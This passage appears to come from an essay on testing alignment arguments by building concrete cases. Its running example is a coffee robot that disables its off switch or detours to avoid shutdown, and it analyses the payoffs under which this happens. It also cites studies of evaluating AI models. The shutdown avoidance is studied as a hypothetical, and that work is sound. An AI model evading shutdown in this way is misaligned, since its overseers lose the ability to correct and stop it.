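The experiments closest to criticising an argument ask students to explain *incorrect* worked examples. The psychologist Robert Siegler gave children problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5, where a common mistake is to write 12. Children asked to explain why the right answer was right and why a wrong answer was wrong learned more than those who explained only right answers. In 2013, Julie Booth and colleagues similarly found that algebra students who explained a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions learned more about what the parts of an equation mean than those who explained only correct ones.

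Beginners may need help to learn from incorrect solutions. In 2007, Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl published experiments in which students studied worked probability problems. A mixture of correct and incorrect solutions improved transfer for students who already knew the subject fairly well. Students who knew less did better with correct solutions alone, though highlighting the errors helped them. A newcomer to alignment might likewise learn little from the 2015 corrigibility formula unless somebody first pointed to the vertical bar.

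Students in Siegler's and Booth's studies knew that a solution was wrong before they explained why. Someone reading an alignment argument has to decide whether it is wrong, often when experts disagree, and the error may lie in an assumption that appears in none of the steps. The studies also tested students on solving later problems, so even those who gained most from studying errors may not have become better at finding unmarked ones.

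## How can one argument be checked in both forms?

Students who learned from incorrect solutions already knew which ones were wrong. Someone reading an argument about AI has to find the mistake first, and it may lie in a premise that nobody wrote down. One way to look for it is to turn the symbols into a case, try to break the case, and then go back to the symbols:

1. Name a particular thing for every variable.
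2. Calculate the smallest case that still involves a choice.
3. Change one feature at a time until the conclusion fails.
4. State the premise that the failure reveals.
5. Write the argument again with that premise included.

Concreteness fading, a teaching method, also moves from a concrete case to symbols, but the teacher already knows that the symbols are right. When we check an argument this way, the symbols should change if the argument was missing something.

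### Breaking the coffee robot

The office kitchen example already covers the first two steps. The robot makes one trip, has two possible actions, and faces a 10% chance that someone in the corridor switches it off. Cutting the wire to the switch is worth 1 point, and leaving it alone is worth 0.9.

The robot loses no points by cutting the wire in this case. If cutting it took long enough for the coffee to get cold, and the robot lost 0.2 points for that, cutting would be worth 0.8 and the robot would leave the switch alone. The argument therefore needs the premise that the robot loses less by disabling the switch than it expects to gain. In this example, the expected gain is 0.1 points.

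We can also vary what the robot values. The equations treat a shutdown as if it meant no coffee ever, but somebody might switch the robot back on ten minutes later. If a late cup is worth 0.95, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995, and a cost of more than 0.005 points is enough to deter the robot. (Rewarding it for the shutdown itself is riskier, as the coin and the arm showed.)

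The robot's options matter too. Cutting the wire helps only if people have no other way to stop it. If they would stand in the doorway on the same 10% of trips, the robot gains nothing by cutting it. But suppose the robot can avoid the corridor by taking a longer route that lowers its score by 0.01 points. That route is worth 0.99, so the robot takes it even when cutting the wire would lower its score too much. The robot still evades shutdown, so the worry behind the argument holds even though the conclusion that it cuts the wire is wrong.

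### Changing two features together

So far, people have pressed the switch at random. Suppose that on 10% of trips the robot would scald somebody with the coffee, and that people press the switch on exactly those trips. This makes no difference to a robot that scores 1 point for every cup it delivers. We could instead keep the random presses and change the goal, so that a trip on which the robot scalds somebody is worth −5 points instead of 1. That robot cuts the wire as well. It leaves the switch alone only if we make both changes:

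| What the robot values | People press at random | People press only on dangerous trips |
|---|---|---|
| Cups | Cut 1, leave 0.9 | Cut 1, leave 0.9 |
| Cups, but not scalding anyone | Cut 0.4, leave 0.36 | Cut 0.4, leave 0.9 |

Someone who tried each change separately would have missed this, so the third step should include pairs of changes if there is time. The bottom-right cell is a small version of the Off-Switch Game, in which the robot waits because a press is evidence about what people want.

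We can now write the argument again. Let *s* be the fraction of trips that cutting the wire would save from a shutdown, and let V be the average value of finishing *those* trips. U(off) is what the robot gets if someone switches it off, and *c* is the cost of cutting the wire. The robot cuts the wire if:

*s* × (V − U(off)) > *c*

In the original case, the inequality is 0.1 × (1 − 0) > 0, which is true. In the bottom-right cell, it is 0.1 × (−5 − 0) > 0, which is false.

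The original algebra contained no invalid step, so Russell was right to call the result a simple mathematical observation. But it assumed that *c* is zero, that nobody restarts the robot, that people have no other way to stop it, and that coffee is worth just as much on the trips people want to stop as on any others. The last assumption is easy to overlook because the original equations used the same U(coffee) for every trip. It holds automatically for a robot whose goal counts only cups of coffee. LeCun could therefore accept every line of the algebra and still deny that anyone would build a robot with that goal. Changing the kitchen scenario cannot show whether training might produce one by accident.

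### Reviewers with a specific job

No published experiment seems to have tested this whole procedure on arguments about AI. Software engineers have tested a related idea, that reviewers find more faults when each has something specific to look for. Before anyone writes a program, reviewers look for mistakes in its *requirements specification*, the document that sets out what the program should do. They usually rely on their own judgement or a general checklist.

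Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, compared both approaches with a third, which they called "scenarios". These were reading procedures, not stories, and each described how to search for one class of fault. One dealt with data types, another with safety properties, and another with ambiguous or missing information. The reviewers were 48 graduate students in computer science, and the specifications were in a formal notation for control systems.

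Reviewers who used scenarios found more of the faults their scenarios covered than other reviewers did, and no fewer of the rest. Reviewers who used checklists did no better than those who had no method. When reviewers met to pool their results, they lost about as many faults as they added, so the meetings produced no net gain. Porter and Votta later found the same advantage for scenarios among eighteen professional developers at Lucent Technologies.

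Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio repeated the experiment independently in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*. They found no evidence that scenarios worked better, although they agreed about the meetings. The evidence for giving reviewers specific jobs is therefore mixed. If the original result carries over to arguments about AI, an instruction such as "look for hidden assumptions" may be too general to help much, and "find out what happens if the switch costs something to disable" may be more useful.

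### How small can the case be?

The second step relies on small cases to reveal mistakes in general arguments. In software engineering, Daniel Jackson's *small scope hypothesis* is the similar idea that most design faults show up in some small instance, so it is worth checking every instance up to a modest size.

Jackson built this idea into Alloy, a language for describing designs, with a tool that automatically searches for counterexamples. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how researchers used Alloy to study WGSL, a language for programs that run on graphics chips. WGSL's specification includes an analysis meant to catch programs whose parallel parts fail to wait for one another properly. The researchers found faults in the analysis, and all the resulting changes went into the specification. Their tool did not work well on large examples, but this turned out not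 to matter much.

Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, tested the hypothesis by making small random changes to working programs, a method others had already used on Java programs. They took programs that solve puzzles and planning problems and created up to 300 versions of each, with one change per version, such as a deleted rule or two swapped names. They then ran every version on every permitted input up to a given size, measured by the number of different objects in the input, and counted the versions whose output ever differed from the original's.

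| Program | Altered versions caught, by size of input |
|---|---|
| Finding what can be reached in a network | 25% at size 1, 96% at size 2, 100% at size 3 |
| Colouring a map so that neighbours differ | 22% at size 2, 43% at size 3, 95% at size 4 |
| Moving a knight around a chessboard | 0% at size 5, 77% at size 6, 78% at size 7 |

Many of the versions that escaped detection weren't faulty, because the change had affected a redundant part of the program. Oetsch and colleagues checked the remaining versions, or at least a random sample of them, by hand and concluded that small inputs were enough to catch all the real faults. But the knight example shows that a case can be too small to reveal anything.

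The coffee robot has the same problem. At a cost of 0.2 points, it left its switch alone for a single cup. Now give it two trips, each with a 10% risk of a shutdown that lasts for good:

Leaving the switch alone: 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.71

Cutting the wire: 2 − 0.2 = 1.8

The robot still cuts the wire, because it incurs the penalty once and benefits twice. Someone who considered only one cup would have concluded that a penalty of 0.2 is enough to protect the switch.

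*A Dual-Engine for Early Analysis of Critical Systems* (2014) explains that any counterexample Alloy's bounded search finds is genuine, but finding none shows only that none exists up to the size searched. There is also no general way to choose a size that is large enough. Oetsch and colleagues proved that, even for a simple class of programs, no algorithm can always tell whether passing every test up to a given size guarantees that a program is correct.

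*Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) describes a technique that proves, for certain programs, that any failure must also occur on a small input, so checking small inputs is enough. It works when a program handles large inputs in much the same way as small ones. A scenario with ten cups of coffee is likewise much like one with two. The same reasoning doesn't extend to an argument that an AI will be too complicated for people to oversee, because people can understand any case small enough to work through by hand.

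### What the procedure misses

Oetsch and colleagues could tell when a program was wrong by comparing it with the original. An argument about AI has no correct original to compare against, so the reader has to judge whether each changed case is a fair objection. For example, whether it is reasonable to suppose that someone restarts the robot after ten minutes depends on the office.

The procedure also can't reveal a feature that nobody thinks of changing. A tool like Alloy could search for values of *p* and *c* at which the robot leaves its switch alone, but only if somebody had already added *c* to the model. Missing features are harder to notice when the story is written from the equations, because the story tends to leave out whatever they leave out. In the first version, the person in the corridor had no reason for pressing the switch, since *p* is only a number. It may help to ask someone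 who hasn't seen the equations to describe what would happen in the kitchen.

False bridge premises can go undetected at every step. We can vary the robot's utilities without learning whether real AI systems have anything like a utility function. Varying a model sometimes reveals that its result depends on an arbitrary choice. For example, splitting the shutdown state in two raises the share of goals that favour shutdown from 1 in 4 to 2 in 5, which hints at the problem with Dreamland. But it doesn't reveal which way of dividing the states is right.

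### Can AI do the checking?

In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that people can check some work with formal methods and some with experiments. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people mostly have to evaluate by thinking about it and seeing whether they are persuaded. He considers this a comparatively weak form of evaluation, and notes that people already disagree about which alignment research is good.

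A computer can check the algebra in the coffee robot's argument, and an experiment can show whether a particular trained system disables its off switch. Whether the result is evidence about much more capable systems is largely a conceptual question.

AI is already very useful for the formal part, since a program such as Lean can check its proofs line by line. It also does well when experiments provide feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate AI carried out. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power for experiments about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

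Models are much worse at judging research before anyone has done it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

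With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The human figure comes from unusually clear cases. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed only about 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then had them talk in pairs and revise their scores, and kept only preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence and that separated the proposals by at least two points out of five. The models had no such discussion. The results show that neither a model nor one researcher working alone is a dependable judge of safety proposals, but they don't show that the model is worse.

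Choosing between research proposals is also different from finding faults in an argument. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to fault-finding. They collected 560 short texts defending positions in areas such as decision theory and AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against them, then compared models' ratings of the arguments with experts'. The index combines these results with a test of whether models' beliefs are consistent, for example whether a model commits the conjunction fallacy, and 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory.

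Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6. Guessing would score 0, and Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the decision theory questions right. A current model can therefore probably work out what evidential and causal decision theory each recommend to two copies of a program, but it is less reliable at judging how much an objection damages an argument. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, so this gap may not last. One researcher rated nearly all the arguments, while others rated only some, so the score partly measures agreement with that researcher.

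In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the LessWrong user frmsaul (2026) suggests giving AI the safety tasks with easily checked numerical scores, which even an untrusted system could do. People would still decide which scores matter. The work of checking an argument can be divided in a similar way. If a reader asks a model whether the argument about the coffee robot is sound, she has to trust its answer. If she asks for a case in which the robot leaves its switch alone, she can check the arithmetic herself, though she still has to decide whether a real robot would ever be in that situation.
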